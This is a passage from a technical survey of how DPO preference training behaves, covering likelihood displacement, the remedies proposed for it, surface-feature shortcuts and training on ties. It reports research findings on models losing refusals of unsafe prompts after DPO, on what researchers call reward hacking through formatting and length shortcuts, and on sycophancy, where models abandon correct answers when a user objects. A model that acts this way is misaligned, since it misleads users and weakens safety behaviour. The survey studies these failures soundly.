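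Fisch and colleagues prove the general version for two responses of equal length. An upper bound on the chosen response's probability falls throughout training. In this example, the bound is $e^{-3\tau}$. Probability moves towards strings that repeat the word with the largest surplus in the chosen response. The decline is fastest when the chosen response contains many different words and differs from the rejected one in only a few.

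By contrast, when a pair has no words in common, such as "warm funny clever film" and "slow dull empty mess", and those eight words are the whole vocabulary, the scores of all four chosen words rise together. The chosen response's probability climbs from 1 in 4,096 towards 1 in 256. Fisch and colleagues conclude that stopping training early enough to protect the similar pairs may underfit the distinct ones.

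The toy model cannot confine its change to the place where the two texts differ. A real language model uses the context, so it could learn to prefer "good" to "bad" only after "the film was", which would make the chosen response more likely. How far the toy model's behaviour carries over to a real model depends on how much the network's internal representations of the two responses overlap.

### Similarity inside the model

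Early work focused on similarity between the text of the two responses. *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) analysed pairs with a small edit distance, where changing a few tokens turns one response into the other. Shared opening tokens cancel out of the DPO gradient. Identical tokens after the first difference do not, because the model predicts them from different contexts, and training can lower their probability in the chosen response.

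Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, turned to similarity as the model represents it. At each position a language model computes a hidden embedding, a vector from which its last layer predicts the next token. Let $H_c$ be the sum of these vectors over the positions of the chosen response and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

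$$\text{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r - \lVert H_c\rVert^2,$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement.

The effect of one small training step explains this form. With step size $\eta$ and a single pair, the DPO gradient changes the log-probability of the chosen response and the log-ratio gap by approximately

$$\eta\beta\sigma(-m)\big(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - g_c\cdot g_r\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \eta\beta\sigma(-m)\,\lVert g_c-g_r\rVert^2,$$

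where $g_c$ and $g_r$ are again the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The second expression is never negative, so the gap grows. The first is negative when $g_c\cdot g_r$ exceeds $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$, which happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is the longer one. The CHES score tests the same inequality with embeddings in place of gradients.

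Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes", because the probabilities of both negative answers fall. Razin and colleagues found the same failure when they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, describe another case from that work, in which Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO training.

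Razin and colleagues removed the pairs with problematic CHES scores, which could work better than adding a term to the loss that raises the chosen responses' likelihood. Chen and colleagues object that this discards whatever the model could learn from those pairs. Their method makes small random changes to the model's weights, checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. However, they select pairs whose two responses have similar log-probabilities under the reference model. Two unrelated texts can have equal log-probabilities, so this criterion and CHES may pick out different pairs.

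### Why the model's favourite answers gain most

Ren and Sutherland, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), gave the name "squeezing effect" to a related pattern: pushing down an unlikely response moves probability to whatever the model already considers most likely. The cause is the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores (logits) into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of token $y$ changes the logits by

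$$\Delta z_y = -\eta(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = \eta\,p_j \quad\text{for every other token } j.$$

Each other token's logit thus rises in proportion to its current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a step with $\eta=1$ pushes down the last one. The new probabilities are 80%, 14%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The most likely token gained ten percentage points, mostly from the two middle tokens, which training did not target. If the chosen response contains the 20% token at this position, the step made that response less likely.

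Pushing down the most likely token has a much milder effect. The same step applied to the 70% token gives probabilities of 60%, 28%, 11% and 1.2%, so all the alternatives become more likely. Negative updates become destructive when training repeatedly applies them to a response that is already improbable.

Mouiche and Bahi reproduced the squeezing effect in a logistic regression with 50 classes, confirming that it does not require a neural network. In their Pythia-410M run, the log-probability of the model's top predictions rose by 5.9, while the log-probabilities of the chosen, rejected and unrelated responses all fell.

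This also gives a reason to expect less displacement with on-policy data. A model gives reasonable probability to responses it has just written, whereas a response from elsewhere may start out improbable. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, tested this on mathematics problems with Baichuan2-13B. GPT-4 gave full marks to 32.2% of the model's answers before DPO, 37.1% after training on pairs of its own responses, and 26.8% after training on pairs from other sources. The rejected responses also lost probability most slowly in the on-policy run. For the 33-billion-parameter version, the figures were 44.5%, 47.5% and 46.6%, so training on off-policy pairs did not lower the score. The two sets of pairs differed in style and quality as well as starting probability, because in the off-policy pairs the chosen response was the dataset's own solution and the rejected one came from a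 weaker model.

The "3D" in the title stands for a drastic drop in the rejected response, degradation into mere suppression of it, and dispersion of probability to unseen responses. Yan and colleagues derive these from the loss's gradients with respect to the two probabilities, whose sizes stand in the ratio

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_r}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_c}\right| = \frac{\pi_c}{\pi_r}.$$

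The ratio grows without bound as $\pi_r$ approaches zero, so they conclude that training eventually does little except suppress the rejected response. They add that reward models avoid this problem because the gradients with respect to the two rewards are always equal in size.

This derivation is weaker than it looks because training adjusts parameters, and by the chain rule the parameter gradient multiplies $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_r$ by $\pi_r g_r$, which cancels the exploding factor. The result is the earlier DPO gradient, in which $g_c$ and $g_r$ carry the same weight, $\beta\sigma(-m)$. The contrast with reward models also disappears, because DPO's gradients with respect to its two implicit rewards are equal in size too. A milder imbalance remains, because a token's effect on its own logit is proportional to $1-p$, which never exceeds one. Tokens that are already likely therefore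 hardly move, while unlikely ones get nearly the full push.

### Similar pairs and easy pairs

Likelihood displacement is worst when the two responses are similar, whereas infinite margins and surface shortcuts are associated with responses that are easy to tell apart. The two formulas for a single training step show how both can be true.

Suppose the model has only two parameters, and the gradients for a similar pair are $g_c=(10,1)$ and $g_r=(11,-1)$. Leaving out the common factor $\eta\beta\sigma(-m)$, one step changes the chosen log-probability by $101-109=-8$ and the rejected one by $109-122=-13$. Both responses become less likely, but the gap between them grows by 5. For a dissimilar pair with $g_c=(10,1)$ and $g_r=(-1,10)$, the chosen log-probability rises by 101 and the rejected one falls by 101. The gap grows by 202, so the dissimilar pair reaches a large margin about forty times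 faster.

The theorems about infinite margins require only that some change in the parameters ranks every pair correctly. This is possible even when the responses in a pair differ by one word, so a dataset can be separable in this sense and still be full of similar pairs. Long training then increases the margins of all of them. Surface shortcuts concern which rule the model learns, and a rule such as "prefer the longer answer" can be wrong even if the chosen responses become more likely.

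The two problems may also occur one after the other in a training run. If dissimilar pairs reach large margins first, their gradient weights shrink first, and late updates come mainly from similar pairs, where displacement is worst. That would fit the concentration of gradient weight Sasaki and Sato measured, though they did not report how similar the pairs with the most weight were.

### Changes to the loss that hold up the chosen response

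The most direct remedy adds a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x).$$

The gradient of the chosen log-probability now has weight $\beta\sigma(-m)+\alpha$. Cho and colleagues point out that with the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the added term is at least ten times as strong as DPO's contribution and does not shrink as the margin grows. When they trained a small Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, the added term pushed the chosen responses towards a probability of 100%, far from the reference model. At $\alpha=0.1$ or below, their plots of the loss look much like those for ordinary DPO.

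DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug*, acts only when the chosen response falls below its probability under the reference model. With $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ for the two implicit rewards, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_c-\hat r_r-\lambda\max(0,-\hat r_c)\big).$$

Policy B from the worked example at the start has implicit rewards of −2.0 for the chosen response and −3.5 for the rejected one, giving a DPO loss of 0.201. With $\lambda=1$, the DPO-Positive penalty reduces its margin from 1.5 to −0.5 and raises its loss to 0.974. Cho and colleagues object that driving the rejected probability to zero still minimises the loss, as long as the chosen probability stays above zero. In their toy example, DPO-Positive stopped the chosen response's probability from falling but hardly raised it, and unseen responses still became more likely.

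Their alternative, Bounded DPO, limits how much the policy can gain by suppressing the rejected response. It replaces $\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)$ in the DPO loss with a mixture,

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x).$$

The mixture can never fall below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$. At $\lambda=0.5$, driving the rejected response to zero therefore adds at most $\log 2$, about 0.7, to the log-ratio gap, and any further gain has to come from the chosen response. If the loss on a single pair never rises during training, the ratio $\pi_\theta(y_c)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r)$ never falls below its starting value $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)$. It follows that

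$$\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\ge(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x),$$

so at $\lambda=0.5$ the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability. With many pairs the guarantee weakens, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises. The optimum for a single pair also gives the chosen response a probability of one, which is overfitting of the familiar, memorising kind.

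Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, try to hold the pair's total probability steady. They add the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a response's probability raised to the power of one over its length, in effect an average probability per token. Both a fall and a rise in the total now cost something. Their method, N-DPO, also normalises the DPO part for length, but they found that the penalty improves results beyond normalisation alone.

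The next table shows results from Cho and colleagues on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and from Im and colleagues on AlpacaEval 2. The AlpacaEval 2 score is the percentage of comparisons with GPT-4 that a judge model awards to the trained model, adjusted for length.

| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval 2, OLMo-7B |
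|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 23.0 | – | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | – | – | – |
| N-DPO | – | – | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 |

Bounded DPO beat DPO by less than two points on IFEval, and by 30.0% to 27.5% on grade-school mathematics problems. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so these differences could partly be chance. More strikingly, the two older remedies did worse than plain DPO on AlpacaEval for all three models, and Llama with the likelihood term fell far below its starting point. One possible reason is that other models wrote UltraFeedback's responses, and an instruction-tuned Llama may already write better ones, in which case imitating the chosen responses would make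 it worse.

Another explanation starts from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that a penalty covering only the responses in the data gives the same DPO loss. Each response contributes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,t\log t$ to the KL penalty, where $t$ is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. This term is lowest at $t=1/e$, about 0.37, not at $t=1$. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as every response in the data, the optimal policy under the narrower penalty therefore cuts every response in the data to 37% of its reference probability or less.

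Their replacement, SquaredPO, uses $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. This changes the implicit reward in the loss from $\beta\log t$ to $\beta(\log t)/t$. When a response's probability falls to half its original value, its implicit reward is $-1.39\beta$ instead of $-0.69\beta$, so a fall in the chosen response's probability raises the loss more. The new reward also peaks at $t=e$, so raising the chosen response's probability beyond 2.7 times its original value no longer lowers the loss. Pipano and colleagues prove that a minimum at $t\ge1$ is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

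They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

The probability of the chosen responses fell under both DPO and SquaredPO, but far less under SquaredPO. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch became less likely in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, but it barely improved on the starting model.

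The last two proposals weaken the push on the rejected response. Yan and colleagues' Flex-DPO gives the rejected response a smaller $\beta$ than the chosen one. It did better than DPO on their mathematics tests, but on poem writing performance suffered when the rejected response's $\beta$ dropped below about 0.08, with the other fixed at 0.1. Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO adjusts the push for each pair:

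$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_c-g\,\hat r_r\big), \qquad g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.1)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. Training treats the gate $g$ as a constant when it computes gradients. The gate is 0.99 at $s=0.2$ and 0.02 at $s=0.02$, so DPO proceeds almost as usual until the rejected response becomes improbable. On Pythia-410M the change in the chosen log-probability went from −11.9 to +1.2, and unrelated responses lost 1.4 units instead of 27.6. The log-probability difference between chosen and rejected responses grew by 8.5 instead of 14.5.

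The preferred responses became more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. The evidence that the models also write better is weak. Judge models rated the gated versions better in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts.

### When a falling probability is harmless

After one epoch in Pipano and colleagues' experiment, DPO had lowered the probability of many chosen responses, but its summaries were still at least as good as SquaredPO's. It also scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2 (29.6% against 29.2%).

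Im and colleagues offer a token-level explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the token whose log-probability fell most in a response had typically lost about 10. A single such token makes a 200-token response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely, even though the model may write much as before at the other 199 positions. If it now uses a good synonym at the remaining position, its response is no worse.

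Sometimes the chosen response should become less likely. The optimal RLHF policy multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, which is below one for any response whose reward is less than $\beta\log Z(x)$. For example, suppose $\beta=1$, the chosen response has reward 1, the rejected one has reward 0, and nearly everything else the model would write has reward 2. Then $Z(x)$ is about $e^2$, and the optimal policy multiplies the chosen response's probability by 0.37 and the rejected one's by 0.14. This can happen when a weaker model wrote both responses.

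Whether displacement does harm therefore depends on which responses gain the probability, and the log-probability of the chosen response doesn't show which ones do. Razin and colleagues detected the failure in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by counting how often it refused unsafe prompts. The chosen refusals could have lost just as much probability if the model had only switched to better-worded refusals.

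## What does the model learn when a surface feature gives the answer away?

When a surface feature predicts which response is labelled "chosen", DPO can lower its loss by learning that feature, even if the feature is unrelated to quality. Much of the evidence comes from preference data made by an inexpensive method, in which one language model writes every chosen response and a smaller model writes every rejected one.

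### Preferring weak responses to weaker ones

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed this recipe in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesised that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak response to a weaker one, even if the model already writes better responses than either. In a first test, they removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the remaining chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it with DPO on the same pairs instead raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

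Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had collected responses from models such as Llama-3.1-70B to 271,000 prompts and used GPT-4o to score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead built their pairs without a judge, taking every chosen response from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. DPO on these pairs, from the same starting point, matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks.

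The developers of OLMo 3 used the recipe for about half of their preference data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones in 125,000 pairs. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected responses from the outputs of 23 models. A further 10,000 pairs came from multi-turn conversations.

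In one controlled experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced quality with something easy to count, the number of bold headings in a response.

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Bold headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings moved its output towards three headings. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised the number to 81, with nearly every word turned into a heading. The DPO loss contains no target for the number of headings, so the model learned to add more and did not stop at three. Geng and colleagues count this as a success because their goal was more headings. In ordinary preference data, headings may only be correlated with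 better answers, and then the same mechanism does harm.

### Single pairs against many models

Curci and colleagues tested how far the recipe generalises. They started from the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the same series as OLMo 3. Many models had written the responses in this dataset, and a judge model had ranked them. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts but had a single pair of models write new responses to all of them, and labelled the larger model's response as chosen. They trained each model for 1,000 steps with 128 pairs per step, and chose the learning rate and $\beta$ using separate questions, some from the same benchmarks as the final evaluation.

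The next table gives the change in the average of seven benchmarks, which cover instruction following, mathematics, coding, science questions and truthfulness.

| Trained model | Many models and a judge | Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | −0.71 |
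| Aya-23-8B | +1.77 | +0.76 |

Data from four other pairs of generators (the models that write the responses) also did much worse than the original data in most cases. To check whether this was because the prompts didn't suit the models being trained, Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the developers had built the dataset for. The original data raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. The five single-pair datasets changed it by −0.14 points on average, ranging from −0.88 to +0.67.

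The single-pair data looked better during training because reward accuracy was about 27% higher than with the original data, and margins were larger. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking. They looked for features the models could have exploited, and the most obvious was length.

| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Chosen is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
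| Many models | Many models | 55.3% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Gemma2-27B | Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo2-32B | OLMo2-1B | 43.8% | −8 |

Length can't fully explain the results, because the OLMo 2 pairs have almost no length bias, yet both did worse than the two Qwen pairs on OLMo2-1B-SFT. So Curci and colleagues also trained a logistic regression classifier on 11 formatting features, including bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers, using responses to grade-school mathematics problems. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, for which guessing gives 50%. The classifier reached 83% on one dataset from an OLMo 2 pair and 100% on another that they picked as an extreme case.

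None of this establishes that formatting caused the poor results. Curci and colleagues did not alter the features directly, for example by stripping the formatting and retraining, because they considered that impractical on such a varied dataset. The comparison also changes both the generators and the labelling method. The original data had many generators and a judge that compared the actual responses, whereas the size rule mislabels every pair in which the smaller model did better. Curci and colleagues treat the quality gap as equal in the two settings, but they replaced every response, so the gap may differ, and a larger gap would also raise reward accuracy.

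The conflict with Geng and colleagues' results remains unexplained. The two papers used different generators, prompts, trained models and benchmarks, and neither varied these one at a time.

### How well one feature predicts the label

Curci and colleagues give a formula for how much a fixed pair of generators reveals. Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bold text. A classifier that sees only this feature guesses that the response with bold text is the chosen one, and flips a coin when both or neither have it. If the larger model uses bold text in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a lower share $p_r$, the classifier's accuracy is

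$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p_c - p_r).$$

To see why, let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has bold text, and $b$ the share in which only the rejected one does. The classifier is right on the first group, wrong on the second, and right half the time on the rest, so its accuracy is $a + \tfrac12(1-a-b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a-b)$. Pairs in which both responses have bold text add equally to $p_c$ and $p_r$, so $a-b = p_c-p_r$.

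With rates of 0.9 and 0.2, the accuracy is 0.85. If the two models use bold text independently of each other, only the chosen response has it in 72% of pairs, and the coin flip decides another 26%, half of them correctly, which gives 0.72 + 0.13. If the smaller model uses bold text only where the larger one does too, only the chosen response has it in 70% of pairs, and the coin flip decides the other 30%, which gives 0.70 + 0.15. Curci and colleagues assume independence in their proof, but the result holds without it.

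An average over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut. Suppose the rates are 0.9 and 0.2 on mathematics prompts and reversed on coding prompts, with equal numbers of each. Overall the feature predicts nothing, but a model that can tell mathematics from code can still reach 85% accuracy on both. Weak features can also be accurate in combination. Twenty independent features with rates of 0.6 and 0.4 are each right only 60% of the time, but a classifier that counts them is right about 90% of the time.

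### How much weight training gives the feature

A model can use a surface feature that predicts which response is preferred, but it won't necessarily do so. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) work out how much DPO relies on such features. They describe each response by a fixed list of features, only some of which determine its quality, and assume that the margin is a weighted sum of the differences in those features, with the weights learned in training.

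While margins are small, one can write down the weights at the lowest point of the loss. Take one quality feature and one surface feature, and let $c$ and $s$ be the differences in them between the chosen and the rejected response. If the margin is $\beta(w_c c + w_s s)$, the surface feature gets the weight

$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s] - \mathbb{E}[cs]\,\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s^2] - \mathbb{E}[cs]^2}.$$

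Moya and colleagues call the first term in the numerator mean bias. It arises when chosen responses have more of the feature on average. The second term, leakage, arises when the feature varies together with quality. Under their Theorem 4.1, either term makes the weight nonzero unless the terms happen to cancel.

That exception can arise in an ordinary case. If labels depend on quality alone, and $s$ is a multiple of $c$ plus unrelated noise, then $\mathbb{E}[s]/\mathbb{E}[c]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[cs]/\mathbb{E}[c^2]$ and the surface feature gets no weight. The feature has to help predict the label after the model has taken quality into account, so a correlation with quality isn't enough. It can help when the model measures quality imperfectly, or when labels don't always follow quality.

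Single-pair data fit the second case, because the larger model's response counts as chosen even where it is the worse one. Suppose that it is better in 80% of pairs ($c=1$) and worse in 20% ($c=-1$), and that the two models use bold text at rates of 0.9 and 0.2, independently of quality and of each other. The formula then gives bold text about three times the weight of quality. In this example one can also minimise the exact loss, without assuming small margins, and the result is

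$$m = \ln(4)\,c + \ln(36)\,s \approx 1.39\,c + 3.58\,s.$$

Each coefficient is the log-odds that the response with that feature is the chosen one, judging by that feature alone (0.8 against 0.2 for quality, 0.72 against 0.02 for bold text). Given a worse response in bold and a better one in plain text, the policy now favours the worse one by a margin of 2.2, or 90% to 10%.

More pairs from the same two generators do not help. They bring the averages in the formula closer to their true values, but those true values produce the unwanted weight. Moya and colleagues split the loss of performance under new conditions into an estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a part due to distribution shift, which remains. They tested this on small neural networks by reversing the surface correlation after training. They report in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better*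 that accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained with DPO to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating helped determine which hotel was better, while features such as building age and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with the hotel's value in the training data. After training, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on new hotels with the same correlation, 74% without it and 64% with it reversed. Testing only on held-out pairs from the training source would have missed these drops in accuracy.

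The formula holds for small margins, but in long DPO runs the margins grow too large for it. On separable data, the tendency towards wide margins then dominates, and it also favours a feature that differs strongly in every pair.

### Sycophancy from data without sycophantic examples

A feature can give the label away without being visible in any single response. Blank and colleagues studied a form of sycophancy in which a model answers a factual question correctly, the user objects ("Are you sure?"), and the model switches to a wrong answer. Across 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 11 objections, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model did this 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. When it was trained on only the single-pair half of the preference data, the rate was 35%. Training on only the other half, which GPT-4.1 had judged, produced less than half the effect of the full dataset.

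Almost nothing in the data teaches this directly. Users correct a fact in only 11 conversations, and their corrections are usually justified. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones.

If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the best predictor of the label is how much more probable a text is under the first model than under the second. When the first model is Qwen3-32B and the second is Qwen3-0.6B, a policy that learns this predictor becomes more like Qwen3-32B in general, including in conversations unlike any in the data. One difference between the two models is that Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often.

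Blank and colleagues tested the idea with 15 DPO runs that used different generator pairs. The logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. When they swapped the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B supplied the chosen responses, the trained model's sycophancy rate fell to 0.6%. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method ranked as most responsible for the sycophancy made no difference. Six other preference losses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. One of them was IPO, so setting a finite target for the margin did not prevent the increase.

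*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It measures sycophancy after each training stage of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, using three benchmarks that test whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, and protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The models' scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

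On the first of these benchmarks, the rate at which OLMo 3 gave in rose from 60.5% to 63.8% with DPO, a much smaller rise than from 12% to 32%. The tests used different levels of pressure. Yang and colleagues asked mathematical and medical questions and had another model write rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations. Blank and colleagues used one-line objections, on questions that every model in their study had answered correctly. DPO may have added little under the heavier pressure because the model already gave in most of the time before it.

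Yang and colleagues ask which stage of training accounts for most of a model's sycophancy, whereas Blank and colleagues ask what DPO adds with a given pair of generators. Their results still overlap. OLMo 3 was the only model whose score rose with preference training on all three of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks. Both groups found that Tülu 3's own DPO stage, which used judged responses from a pool of models, made it slightly better at standing by correct answers. When Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with Qwen3-32B's responses preferred over Qwen3-0.6B's, the model's sycophancy more than doubled. This finding is more relevant to someone choosing generators, although it rests on a single narrow test.

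### Length normalisation and more generators

The implicit reward sums contributions from every token, so small changes per token can add up to a large reward for a long response. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1, the total log-probability rises by 30 for a 300-token response and by 10 for a 100-token response. At $\beta=0.1$, this raises the longer response's implicit reward by 2 more than the shorter one's. Length-normalised DPO divides each response's implicit reward by its number of tokens, which removes the difference in this example.

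Curci and colleagues used this loss in all their runs, with $\beta$ at 5 or 10 to offset the division, and training on single-pair data still gave poor results. Normalisation removes the arithmetical advantage of long responses, but length can still predict the label, and so can every other regular feature of the larger model's responses.

Using more generators can directly reduce how well a surface feature predicts the label. If the same model sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, its habits partly cancel. Suppose the model with the 0.9 rate of bold text writes the chosen response in 60% of pairs and the model with the 0.2 rate does so in 40%. The average gap is then 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14, and bold text predicts the label with an accuracy of 0.57, down from 0.85. This remedy fails if better models also use more bold text, because the gap then remains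 however many generators there are. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

They built a dataset from nine generators, grouped into three tiers by benchmark performance, and always took the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. For comparison, they also mixed generators from the earlier single-pair experiments. The table again shows changes in the average of seven benchmarks.

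| Trained model | Average single pair | Earlier generators, mixed | Nine generators | Many models and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using nine generators gave better results than the average single pair for three of the four models. The mixture of earlier generators tests diversity more cleanly because it adds no new models, and its gains are below half a point. Part of the larger improvement may therefore come from which models Curci and colleagues added rather than how many. The gains also varied by benchmark, with Qwen1.5-4B-Chat improving by 9.1 points on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval but losing an average of 0.9 points on the other six.

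### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in surface features. Developers label each tie at random or include it twice, once with each label. With both labels, its loss at margin $m$ is

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \log(1+e^{m}),$$

which is lowest at $m=0$. The two responses are equally good, so a policy can bring the margin to zero only by reducing the weight on the features in which they differ. Nobody has to name those features in advance.

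In the linear model, and under simplifying assumptions about how the features vary, ties shrink the surface weights at least to the fraction

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of their former size. Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs, and $\lambda$ and $\sigma^2$ measure how much the surface features vary within ordinary pairs and within ties. If ties vary five times as much, a dataset with 25% ties cuts the weights to 0.375 of their size, and one with 10% ties cuts them to 0.64.

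The hotel experiment included two kinds of tie, with a strong or a weak contrast in the surface features.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Random labels and double labels are not quite equivalent for a large model. It can memorise a random label on a tie that appears once, but it cannot fit two opposite labels on the same tie. Moya and colleagues treat the two alike in their theory because they assume a few fixed features, which leave no room for memorising.

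The harder practical problem is finding responses of equal quality. One commenter on the post about tie training pointed out that a judge may see only how good a response looks, so responses labelled as ties may only look equally good. The post's writer agreed that training on ties cannot take a model beyond the best judgement available, but expected it to reduce the model's reliance on cruder cues.

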